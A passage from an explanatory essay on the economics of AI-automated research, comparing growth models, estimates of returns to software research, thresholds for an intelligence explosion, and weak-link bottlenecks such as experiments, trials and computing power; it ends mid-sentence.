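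### What if the main obstacle lies outside research?

AI could take over much of scientists' paperwork, but it would still need permission to run a trial or build a factory. In 2020 an American advisory committee met to consider the Pfizer–BioNTech covid vaccine almost a month after the companies had announced their trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a rule requiring 15 days' notice of such meetings may have been one reason for the delay. If a committee can judge only a hundred proposals a year, ten times as many good proposals will mostly make the queue longer. Established firms could also use AI to write patents and lawsuits that keep newcomers out, so defensive work might grow as fast as research.

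The Economic Innovation Group similarly argues that millions of AI researchers are what the economy needs if ideas are getting harder to find. But if firms have become slower to adopt each other's ideas, or large companies face too little competition, many of the new ideas will go unused. Suppose formal research produces only two fifths of TFP growth, as the direct American estimates suggest, and the other sources of growth don't depend on it. A tenfold jump in research effort would then raise technology by 17 percent after ten years and 35 percent in the long run. AI might also help firms adopt ideas or make goods more cheaply, but those gains would be in addition to the gains from its research.

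The table compares the explanations. Except in the last two rows, the figures show technology or income relative to its old path.

| Why growth stayed flat | Would the same problem affect AI researchers? | Tenfold jump, after ten years | Tenfold jump, in the long run | Thousandfold jump, in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find (β = 3.1) | Yes | 1.5 | 2.1 | 9.3 |
| Researchers became less able | No, if the copies are identical (β = 1.3) | 1.8 | 5.9 | 200 |
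| Researchers have more to learn | Probably much less (β = 2.7) | 1.5 | 2.3 | 13 |
| Researchers duplicate work | Perhaps more than people (λ = ½, β = 3.1) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Research produces only part of growth | Yes | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Researchers spread over more products | Only if the number of products keeps up | Depends on how fast firms add products | 2.2, or permanently faster growth | 10, or permanently faster growth |
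| Red tape, caution and weak competition | Mostly | Little if approvals are the limit | Depends on reform | Depends on reform |

The figure of 200 shows how sensitive the results are to β when the jump is very large. Without the correction for ability, it would be 27. Several of these explanations are probably true at once, so the rows are not competing forecasts, and you can't simply add or multiply them. From the evidence so far, I would put most weight on the first explanation.

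### Does the past rule out faster growth?

In the semi-endogenous model, American growth would have fallen below 2 percent if the G-5 research force hadn't grown about fifteenfold since 1950. Flat growth over that period therefore doesn't show that AI researchers won't raise growth. If the G-5 countries had kept the same 251,000 researchers from 1950 to 1993, TFP growth would have dropped from 1.5 percent a year to about 0.5, and TFP would have risen by 41 percent over the period instead of 91 percent. This assumes β is 3.3, the value that fits those years if there was no duplication.

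The comparison also leaves out speed. Up to 1993, the G-5 research force doubled about every 15 years, just fast enough to keep economic growth constant. A research force that grew fivefold every year would be far more than enough. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that studied the prospects for explosive growth, therefore used the same historical record to argue that economic growth could well slow down as the number of human researchers levels off, but could also speed up enormously if AI takes over their work.

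The pessimistic argument is right if AI adds to research effort only slowly. Growth in the G-5 research force has fallen to a little over 2 percent a year since 1993. If AI added two or three percentage points to that, research effort would only grow as fast as it used to, and economic growth might stay flat even with AI doing a great deal of research.

In *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate with Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy extends the argument from researchers to machines. He points out that machines took over one task after another during the twentieth century, yet growth stayed at about 2 percent. In his example, each research task needs 1 percent more work every year, and machines take over 1 percent of the tasks. People whose tasks are automated move to the remaining tasks and do the extra work there, so growth stays constant. Growth speeds up only if automation gets faster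 or machines take over every task.

Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher who studies AI progress, replied that earlier machines replaced people in small parts of production and often required expensive changes everywhere else. AI that could do anything a person can might take over many tasks at once, and companies can buy computing power much faster than a country can train engineers. The two agreed that faster or complete automation would be necessary, but disagreed about how likely it was. Assuming AI could do most or all human work, Besiroglu gave a 65 percent chance that growth would be at least ten times as fast as in the past century for a decade or more. Clancy gave it a 10 to 20 percent chance, partly because he doubted that growth models work so far outside the conditions they were designed for.

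The historical argument is strongest if the main obstacle lies outside research. Extra research spending did not raise the growth that Fort and colleagues linked to patents. If the reason is that other firms were slow to use new ideas, more AI researchers would face the same problem, however fast their number grew. If the reason is that each further percent of growth needed more ideas, AI research could overcome this by growing fast enough.

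## Could automated research keep accelerating itself?

The examples so far took the number of AI researchers as given, but AI researchers could increase their own number. Human researchers can't do this, because their discoveries make people richer and richer people don't have more children. In earlier centuries, higher output did feed more people. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that growth had sped up over the past million years roughly in proportion to the population, as Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) recounts. AI would restore this feedback, because better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers and higher output pays for more computers.

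People often call the first of these recursive self-improvement, but they mean different things by it. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, notes that some use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth keep speeding up. The weaker kind already exists. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI speeding up the company's AI development, but adds that no system can yet develop its successor alone.

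### The simplest case

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of computers. Let A stand for the efficiency of the software, so that doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers the computers can run. Research effort S is then C × A, where C is computing power, and the idea production function becomes

growth rate of A = θ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers but also makes further progress harder. If β is larger than λ, the added difficulty outweighs the added researchers and growth fades. If the two are equal, the growth rate stays constant. If λ is larger, each doubling comes sooner than the last and growth is explosive.

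Researchers usually express this as a single number, r = λ ÷ β, which they call the returns to software research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is above one, growth keeps accelerating.

The table shows software efficiency relative to the start if the first doubling takes a year and researchers don't duplicate each other's work.

| Years | r = 0.83 (β = 1.2) | r = 1 (β = 1) | r = 1.25 (β = 0.8) |
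|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 16 | 32 | 183 |
| 7 | 35 | 128 | 137,000 |
| 10 | 95 | 1,024 | Infinite after 7.7 years |

In the last column, each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 7.7 years. In the first column, each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the one before, but software still becomes 95 times as efficient in ten years, so even feedback that fades can bring a great deal of progress. The three cases are hard to tell apart in the first year or two.

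The ratio r determines whether growth explodes, but duplicated work still affects how soon, because the timing also depends on the sizes of λ and β. If λ were 0.4 and β 0.32, r would still be 1.25, but efficiency would take 18.5 years to become infinite instead of 7.7.

### What an infinite result means

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that growth in real systems usually follows an S-shaped curve, slowing long before efficiency could become infinite. They add that nobody knows where the slowdown would begin for AI research. The equation could therefore describe several years well and then fail.

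Forethought's 2026 paper raises a different objection, that each round of feedback takes time. AI researchers have to design, train and test a better system before it can help with the next one. The equation above treats this process as continuous, as if every small improvement sped up research immediately. If each round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit into a year, and efficiency can't become infinite however much each round adds. For that to happen, the length of the rounds would have to shrink quickly towards zero.

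In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how automated research could keep accelerating itself. If AI systems doing research take two years to double the speed of computers, they then work twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. In practice, training a model or building a chip factory takes a minimum amount of time.

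A minimum length for each round prevents A from becoming infinite in a finite time, but it still allows explosive growth. Suppose A starts at 1 and gains A² a year. If the gains are continuous, A becomes infinite after exactly one year. If they arrive once a year, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million in the fifth year. The growth rate still rises every year. The minimum delays the acceleration without preventing it, though the delay could be important to anyone trying to respond.

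### When AI does only part of the work

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones brought this feedback into modern growth theory in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They treated research as a collection of tasks, some of which machines can do. If machines do all of them, growth can explode even as ideas get harder to find, as long as the difficulty doesn't rise too fast. They also showed that growth can explode when people still do some tasks, if more work on one task can make up for less on another.

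Suppose AI does a share f of research tasks, and tasks can replace each other to a moderate degree (an elasticity of substitution of one). Multiplying the amount of AI work by k then multiplies total research effort by k^f. If AI does a fifth of the tasks, ten times as much AI work raises total effort by 58 percent. Partial automation weakens the feedback but doesn't stop it.

Higher output can make up for some of that weakness. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho consider an economy where machines do all the research and people invest a constant share of output in more machines. Here a is the percentage by which output rises when the number of machines rises by 1 percent. Growth explodes if r + a is above one, stays constant if it equals one and slows if it is below one.

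If a is about one third, a common figure for capital's share of today's economy, r has to be above two thirds for growth to explode. For the economy as a whole, a β of 3.1 gives an r of only 0.32. At that value, automating all research would not make growth explode unless machines also took over more than two thirds of ordinary production.

### Several kinds of research at once

But ideas get harder to find much faster in some fields than in others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network in which progress in one kind of research speeds up the others. The main kinds are research on AI software, computer hardware and everything else.

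When effective computing power (hardware multiplied by software efficiency) rises by 1 percent, research effort rises by f percent in a sector where AI does a share f of the research. If nothing else changes, technology in that sector eventually improves by f ÷ β percent. Better chips and software add directly to effective computing power. Better technology in other sectors raises output, and some of the extra output is spent on more computers. If these gains together raise effective computing power by more than the original 1 percent, each round of improvement leads to a larger one.

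Growth therefore explodes if

f ÷ β for software + f ÷ β for hardware + f ÷ β for general research > 1

This assumes no duplication. Davidson and colleagues use a β of about 1 for software. They take their values for hardware (0.2) and general research (3.1) from Bloom and colleagues.

Hardware matters most because its β is so low. If AI does 20 percent of hardware research and nothing else, the sum is 0.2 ÷ 0.2, or exactly one: 1 percent more computing power leads to 0.2 percent more chip research, which eventually makes chips 1 percent better. If AI does the same share of software and hardware research, each percentage point of automation adds 0.06 to the sum, so the threshold falls to 17 percent. Including general research lowers it only to about 16 percent. Automating the same share of ordinary production raises output directly and brings the threshold to just under 14 percent. Davidson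 and colleagues put the threshold for automation everywhere at 13 percent.

By contrast, software could reach the threshold alone only if AI did all software research. Even full automation of general research would contribute just 0.32.

These thresholds are surprisingly low, and they depend heavily on the figure for chips, which comes from counting transistors. Measuring transistor width instead gives a β of about 0.4, which would double the threshold for hardware alone to 40 percent and raise the threshold for software and hardware together to 29 percent.

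The chip industry's history is another reason for doubt. Engineers have used computers to design chips for decades, so some of this feedback must already exist. Yet the number of transistors per chip grew at a steady 35 percent a year while research effort rose 18-fold. Perhaps computers did much less than a fifth of the work. If not, either the difficulty of improving chips must rise faster than transistor counts suggest, or the human tasks must be harder to replace than assumed in the model.

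Crossing a threshold also doesn't mean growth will explode soon. Suppose AI did 25 percent of hardware research while the number of human chip researchers and spending on computers stayed constant. Chip progress would start at 35 percent a year and take about 29 years to reach twice that rate.

AI has hardly begun to speed up its own development by raising economic output. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimate that each year computing power per dollar has grown 1.5-fold, spending on AI hardware has grown 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms has grown threefold. Together, these increase effective computing power about tenfold a year. But spending grew because investors moved money into AI, not because the economy grew 2.5-fold. Once AI takes up a large share of investment, spending can keep rising at that pace only if output does too.

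### The six-year simulation

Davidson and colleagues also simulate a case where AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. They chose the starting values to match recent trends in AI progress. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years.

The condition shows why. With β at 1, fully automated software research contributes exactly one to the sum, which alone would keep software progress constant. Automating 5 percent of hardware research adds 0.25, and the other sectors together add less than 0.1. The sum is about 1.3, far enough above one to leave some room for error. Growth would still explode, though later, if AI did only three quarters of software research, or all of it but no hardware research.

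The six-year figure depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that AI takes over all software research at once, and that β stays constant while technology advances far beyond anything in the data. The simple version also assumes that automated tasks can make up for those that people still do. Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation advances fast enough.

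β for software is the least certain number. If it were 1.5 instead of 1, software would contribute only 0.67, and the sum would come to just under one. Progress would then slow down instead of exploding. With 5 percent automation elsewhere, r for software has to be above about 0.7. If β for chips is 0.4, r has to be a little over 0.8.

### How fast do returns diminish in AI software?

Erdil and colleagues' best data are on Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved for years. They measured its efficiency by how much less computing power it needed to play equally well, and research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This suggests that progress in chess software would fade if it depended only on its own feedback, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an r above one.

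The estimate of r depends heavily on the method. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55 percent a year while testing grew 23 percent, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. That shortcut works only if both series have grown steadily for long enough, and these had not. Erdil and colleagues instead fitted the whole equation to 255 measurements of the program's progress, allowing for random jumps such as the one in 2020, when developers added a small neural network.

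For other kinds of software, the only data were an average rate of progress and a count of the people publishing on the subject. The estimates also depend on assumptions about which values are plausible. Most are above one, but they are very uncertain.

They also estimated r from Bloom and colleagues' data on TFP and research in the United States, and got about 0.25, close to the original estimate. But they couldn't rule out that measured research had no effect on TFP. The two series rise together so smoothly that researchers can learn only about as much about λ and β separately from the 66 years of data as they could from three independent observations. This is a serious weakness in the evidence for the whole economy, though it matters less here because general research adds so little to the explosion condition.

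Language models are a more relevant case. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, counted research papers and estimated an r well above one. But counting papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and owe much to research on computer vision.

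They also measured research effort using OpenAI's staff and computing power. In continuously compounded terms, computing power grew about 130 percent a year and staff 85 percent. Research effort therefore grew 115 percent a year if computing power gets two thirds of the weight, as its share of spending suggests. Software efficiency grew about 110 percent a year, so the estimate of r is just under one. This measure leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so the true r may be higher.

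The table lists these estimates alongside a more recent one for the cost of running AI. The ranges are 90 percent intervals, except those for chess and running costs, which are 95 percent.

| Source | Kind of software | Measure of research effort | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | Tests of changes | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
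| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Logic solvers | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Running costs of AI | Staff at AI companies | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

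Most central estimates are above one, but most of the ranges include values above and below one. The chess estimate has the best data, but chess programs are much simpler than language models, so the language model estimate is more relevant. All the estimates come from periods when researchers had growing amounts of computing power for experiments. Ho and Whitfill calculate that holding computing power fixed could cut r to a third of its estimated value, which would put all their estimates below one. Whitfill and Wu (2025) got conflicting results from two versions of their model in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

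### More researchers and better ones

These estimates treat software progress as a way to run more AI researchers, not better ones. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore separates efficiency (how much work AI does with a given amount of computing power) from capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all).

He finds that growth explodes only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI gets more efficient at the tasks it can already do, but the tasks it can't do still limit growth. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks, so the total amount of work AI can do doesn't grow.

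Tadepalli combined four estimates of how fast AI efficiency improves, meaning how fast the computing power needed for the same task falls. On average, efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the continuously compounded growth rate of efficiency by that of staff gives an r of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli used METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributed 46 percent of this growth to better software. Using the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimated that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining human work. On these figures, capability is improving 3.45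 times as fast as an explosion requires.

That conclusion depends on METR's tasks resembling real research. If long projects make up a larger share of AI research than of METR's tests, each doubling of the time horizon would automate less of that research. Tadepalli's 95 percent interval for the capability figure runs from 0.60 to 8.22, so capability could still be the obstacle.

He then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges. Growth exploded in 49 percent of them. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent, and uncertainty about how fast it improves mattered more than all the other inputs combined. None of the combinations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent in the fastest fifth.

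The 49 percent depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose and is not a probability that growth will explode. The evidence on efficiency is also inconsistent. One of his four sources finds that the computing power AI needs falls by a factor of 3.2 each year, while another, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, finds a gain of about 9 percent a year. If the second figure were right, r would be about 0.1 and the feedback would fade quickly. His model also leaves out the possibility that AI could eventually do every research task, and it counts better-than-human judgement only as extra efficiency.

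### How the forecasts have changed

Earlier forecasts were mostly about what would happen once AI could do nearly all research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that feedback could then overcome diminishing returns. Its estimates of r ranged from 1 to 4, according to Tadepalli's comparison of published figures, and a later Forethought study that year lowered the central estimate to 1.2. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07. Recent estimates have therefore moved closer to the threshold, where small errors in r change the conclusion about whether research keeps accelerating.

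The network model, by contrast, makes explosive growth look more likely. In their 2023 debate, Clancy and Besiroglu agreed that faster growth would require either faster automation or the automation of every task. Davidson and colleagues find that automating a fixed and fairly small share of tasks can be enough if it includes chip research. Even with the r of 0.83 from chess, their sum for full software automation and 5 percent automation elsewhere would be above one. But this second route to explosive growth depends on the doubtful figure for chips.

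On current evidence, an explosion driven by software alone is about as likely as not, provided that AI takes over software research and has enough computing power for experiments. Including hardware and output makes an explosion more likely in the models, but chips and factories take longer to build than software, so that feedback would probably be slower. METR's researchers, who helped write a separate 2026 paper on the economics of AI research, also conclude that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least sure how much a more capable AI model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. AI companies could measure this directly, and the researchers have published a list of the data they would like the companies to release.

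## What could keep faster research from becoming faster growth?

Most models of explosive growth let extra work on one task make up for too little work on another, but real projects often don't allow this. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because cold weather had stiffened its rubber O-ring seals, and better computers would not have saved it. Michael Kremer named a 1993 theory of production after those seals. Economists call tasks that can't make up for one another weak links, because the scarcest of them limits the total. Research may therefore not speed up much if AI does some research tasks extremely well and others hardly at all. Even if research does speed up, the economy may not if building and testing don't speed up too.

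### What infinite productivity would be worth

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is zero, no substitution is possible, so a builder with unlimited bricks but no extra bricklayers builds no extra houses. If σ is one or more, unlimited output from a single task is enough to make total output unlimited. Tasks are weak links when σ is below one, because the other tasks then still limit total output.

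Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, suppose that machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. If those tasks used to account for a share s of all costs, output rises by the factor

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

The table shows the resulting gain in output.

| Tasks with infinite productivity | Share of costs | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
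|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive work | One third | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Half of all work and capital | 50% | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |
| Nine tenths of all work and capital | 90% | 78% | 168% | 900% | 99,900% |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3 for their main estimates. At that value, perfect, free software would raise American output by less than 1 percent. They assume cognitive work earns half of all pay, or a third of GDP. Making all of this work infinitely productive would raise output by about 19 percent (they report 18).

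According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Charles Jones also reached 19 percent in a summer 2026 essay, but he put cognitive work at half of all inputs. With that share, the formula gives 19 percent if σ is 0.2. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that Jones and Tonetti have since adopted this value of σ.

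These gains are small partly because the formula holds everything else fixed, including the number of people doing the remaining work. With σ at 0.3, output would rise by about 48 percent instead of 19 if the cognitive workers all moved to the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there. Higher output would also pay for more machines and buildings, which would raise output further.

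The best evidence that σ is low comes from computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share of the economy's income should have grown enormously. Instead, that share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Most studies estimate the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such figures as an upper limit for σ, because firms can also respond to high wages by automating whole tasks. But all this evidence comes from machines that could do only a narrow range of jobs, so although it shows how scarce the remaining tasks were, it doesn't show how long machines will be unable to do them.

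### How much past growth came from automation?

Jones and Tonetti describe production as a fixed list of tasks, and a firm gives a task to a machine once that costs less than paying a person. At the moment of the switch the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving faster than people do. TFP growth is then

baseline growth + capital's share of income × machines' lead

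Baseline growth includes everything that raises productivity, including people getting better at their tasks. The machines' lead is their yearly rate of improvement minus people's, in percentage points.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that in American private business between 1950 and 2023, baseline growth was at most −0.1 percent a year and the machines' lead was at least 3.6 points. Multiplying that lead by capital's share of income, about 35 percent, and adding baseline growth gives the actual TFP growth of 1.2 percent a year. They calculate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, the sector would have lost at least 87 percent of that growth. Machines would have kept improving at their old tasks, but the tasks left to people would have increasingly held back output.

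This calculation requires a record of which tasks machines did in each decade, and nobody had one. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI system that searches the web and writes reports, to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the decades. By its estimates, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. This means machines took over an average of about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

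Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement", and their results depend heavily on it. If the true automation rate were half as high, the machines' lead could be as small as 0.1 points a year, and nearly all TFP growth could have come from other sources. In January 2026 they put the lead at 5 points or more across the industries they studied, but by March they had lowered this to 3. The general picture of firms sustaining growth by steadily automating more tasks is plausible, but the figure of 87 percent is much less certain.

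### Two futures with weak links

Jones and Tonetti then let automation lead to more automation. They assume that firms spend a constant share of output on research and that β is 3. New ideas improve machines, so machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. The model also assumes that research uses the same mix of people and machines as everything else, so AI automates research no sooner than it automates shops and factories.

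In the first scenario, machines keep improving as they have in private business as a whole. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be with constant growth.

In the second scenario, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite by about 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Newer results, in the slides for Charles Jones's May 2026 talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, show growth of 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040. Jones and Tonetti regard the two scenarios as extremes and expect something in between.

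If machines can never take over the last 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to half a percent a year, the rate at which the model assumes people get better at their work. If machines eventually take over every task, growth explodes. But in the first scenario, income follows almost the same path for 75 years whether or not machines eventually take over every task, so we could not tell from growth figures over the next few decades which outcome we are heading for.

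In an essay with the same title as his talk, Charles Jones concludes that the large gains will arrive only after AI has removed the vast majority of weak links. He notes that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

### Bottlenecks inside research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) studies how much AI could speed up a single field of research on a fixed budget. His answer depends on the share of tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and σ, which he usually sets at one half.

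A laboratory can spend the money it saves on the tasks that are still scarce, so the gain is larger than in Jones and Tonetti's formula. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that used to take up a share s of the budget, research speeds up by the factor

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Equipment, materials and buildings take up about a third of research spending, so making all of them infinitely productive would make research only 2.25 times as fast. For a larger speed-up, AI also has to take over work that people do. The table shows the speed-up for different shares, with σ at one half. The last column assumes that half of the spending on equipment, materials and buildings stays as it is, because AI can't replace a telescope or a building.

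| Share of human research tasks AI takes over | All equipment infinitely productive | Half of equipment unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25× | 1.4× |
| 25% | 4× | 2.25× |
| 50% | 9× | 4× |
| 75% | 36× | 9× |
| 90% | 225× | 18× |
| All | No limit | 36× |

To make research ten times as fast, infinitely capable AI would have to take over 53 percent of human tasks in the first case and 78 percent in the second. Millions of AI geniuses that can do only some research tasks could therefore speed up research less than a more ordinary system that can do nearly all of them. These figures describe only the initial speed-up, which fades as ideas get harder to find.

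Benjamin Jones bases his value of σ partly on an earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields. In the typical field, σ was about one half. But that study was about how different people's contributions combine in a team, and AI and laboratory work may combine differently.

He also notes that inverting one of the large matrices now used in his own field, economics, would take him a lifetime by hand, while his computer does it in a minute. Yet economics has not sped up by anything like that factor. This is good evidence that faster calculation soon runs into other limits. It is weaker evidence about AI that can also choose the question and interpret the answer.

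The limits differ greatly between fields. Nearly all the work in pure mathematics or software design is thinking, so capable AI could greatly speed up progress there. Drug development and particle physics depend much more on experiments. In a 2026 talk at the San Francisco Fed, *AI in Research & Development*, Benjamin Jones described GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that proposed about ten times as many stable materials as scientists had known before. He said a promising material or protein is often only the start of a research project, because somebody still has to find out whether it is useful.

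Benjamin Jones adds that the economy creates a second bottleneck. If software improves a hundred times faster while medicine and construction improve at the same pace as before, people will spend a growing share of their income on medicine and construction, and overall growth will stay close to the rate in those slower sectors. Even a small acceleration would still add up over time. If AI raised productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, living standards would rise about fiftyfold in 150 years instead of fifteenfold.

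### Experiments, patients and computing power

Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, divides research into generating hypotheses and testing them. If AI speeds up only the first part, laboratories will have more good ideas waiting to be tested. The benefit then depends on how much they also invest in testing.

Clinical trials are the clearest example of a test that more thinking can't speed up. If a trial has to follow patients for five years, even a perfect drug takes five years to test. But long trials mainly delay faster growth rather than prevent it. A company with a hundred good designs could run a hundred trials at once and have all the results after five years, provided it could find enough patients and doctors. A shortage of patients would be a more lasting limit. Waiting also does more harm when each trial depends on the result of the last one, since ten in a row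 would take fifty years. AI could help by predicting results well enough to make some of those trials unnecessary.

Research on AI software needs computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily researchers can replace computing power, a measure called σ, and their two models gave opposite answers. In the first, the two replace each other easily, so AI researchers could keep speeding up progress with a fixed stock of chips. The second accounts for the fact that useful experiments may have to be nearly as large as the newest AI models, and so need more computing power every year. In that model σ is close to zero, so extra researchers without extra chips would add almost nothing. Whitfill and Wu had limited data on companies' research computing power and staff pay, and they plan randomised trials to measure σ more directly.

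*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that companies also need chips to run the AI researchers and to train each new model. If a company has a fixed number of chips, running more AI researchers leaves fewer for their experiments. Growth exploded in about half of the simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, but those simulations leave out both experiments and training as possible bottlenecks, so they make an explosion look more likely than it would be if chips were scarce.

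Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett discuss the same limit in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They note that AI software progress and the growth in computing power for experiments have both been unusually fast, at three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, though it can't show how much. They calculate that if σ were 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing, software feedback would run out before efficiency had risen tenfold.

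Progress could still be rapid even if computing power were scarce. If companies kept running three or four times as many experiments each year as the year before, AI researchers would have that many more results to work with. Software progress would then be limited by how fast companies can build chip factories and data centres.

### Would AI be worth more outside research?

Erdil and Barnett argue that most of AI's economic value will come from ordinary work. They accept that automating all research, and nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but a technology able to do that could do much more than research. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. By their estimate, 1 percent more labour raises output about five times as much as 1 percent more research. That fivefold difference relies on the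 low direct estimates of how much growth comes from formal research, so it would shrink if those estimates miss much of that growth.

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will automate research before other jobs. They looked at a list of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and writing grant applications. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of the tasks, including only one of the five most important. The others needed laboratory skills, specialised equipment or the ability to manage a long project. By the time AI can do all of that, they expect it to have taken over a large share of ordinary jobs.

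This argument is strongest for physical work. The list of tasks dates from 2025, and AI has since become much better at long projects on a computer, so some of the other tasks on it may no longer be obstacles. The argument also applies less well to mathematics and software, where research involves little physical work.

In a talk in San Francisco, Benjamin Jones said that AI's most important economic effect is arguably its effect on research, because that could change the rate of growth. Automating a given set of jobs with machines of a given quality raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. GDP may be the wrong measure of what research is worth. Conversable Economist suggests that a few extra decades of healthy life could matter more to people than any effect of AI on economic growth.

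The two views are closer than they look. Erdil and Barnett think AI will speed up science mainly by automating other work, such as building the infrastructure that experiments need. If a lack of laboratories and chips is holding research back, then robots that build them do as much for research as extra AI scientists would. The order still matters, because if Erdil and Barnett are right, AI will transform ordinary jobs well before it transforms science.

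### How fast could the weak links disappear?

Coey (2026) points out in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that a growth economist could have written Jones and Tonetti's model ten years ago, because nothing in it is specific to AI. It therefore gives people who think AI is different little reason to change their minds. The model treats all ideas as one stock, so AI can't improve itself faster than it improves everything else. It also spreads innovation across all tasks, although companies have a strong reason to aim their research at whatever is holding them back. Finally, it keeps λ and β fixed, although AI might help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments.

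Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose number can grow much faster than the human population. This would change less than it seems to, because the model already counts AI that does a person's task as capital, and digital workers don't help with tasks that AI can't do. They would make a big difference if one general system could take over many kinds of work at once. As for aiming research at bottlenecks, companies had the same incentive throughout the twentieth century, and the historical automation rate already reflects their efforts. To raise that rate, AI would have to make those efforts more successful.

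Another reply is that researchers can reorganise their work around whatever is plentiful. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that AI could replace some of what laboratories now spend on things other than labour. For example, a team with unlimited thinking time could run a thousand simulations to choose the one experiment worth doing. That would raise σ over time. But scientists have already reorganised a great deal of research around cheap computing. In a discussion of Benjamin Jones's paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall observed that computers transformed important parts of particle physics, yet people still do a large share of the research tasks. New tools can also create new tasks for people.

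A bottleneck limits growth only while it lasts, so growth can still become explosive in Davidson and colleagues' model when they add bottlenecks, as long as automation removes the remaining human tasks quickly enough.

Jones and Tonetti's equations show how much the speed matters. If capital's share of income is stable, which requires machines to keep improving at the tasks they already do, then

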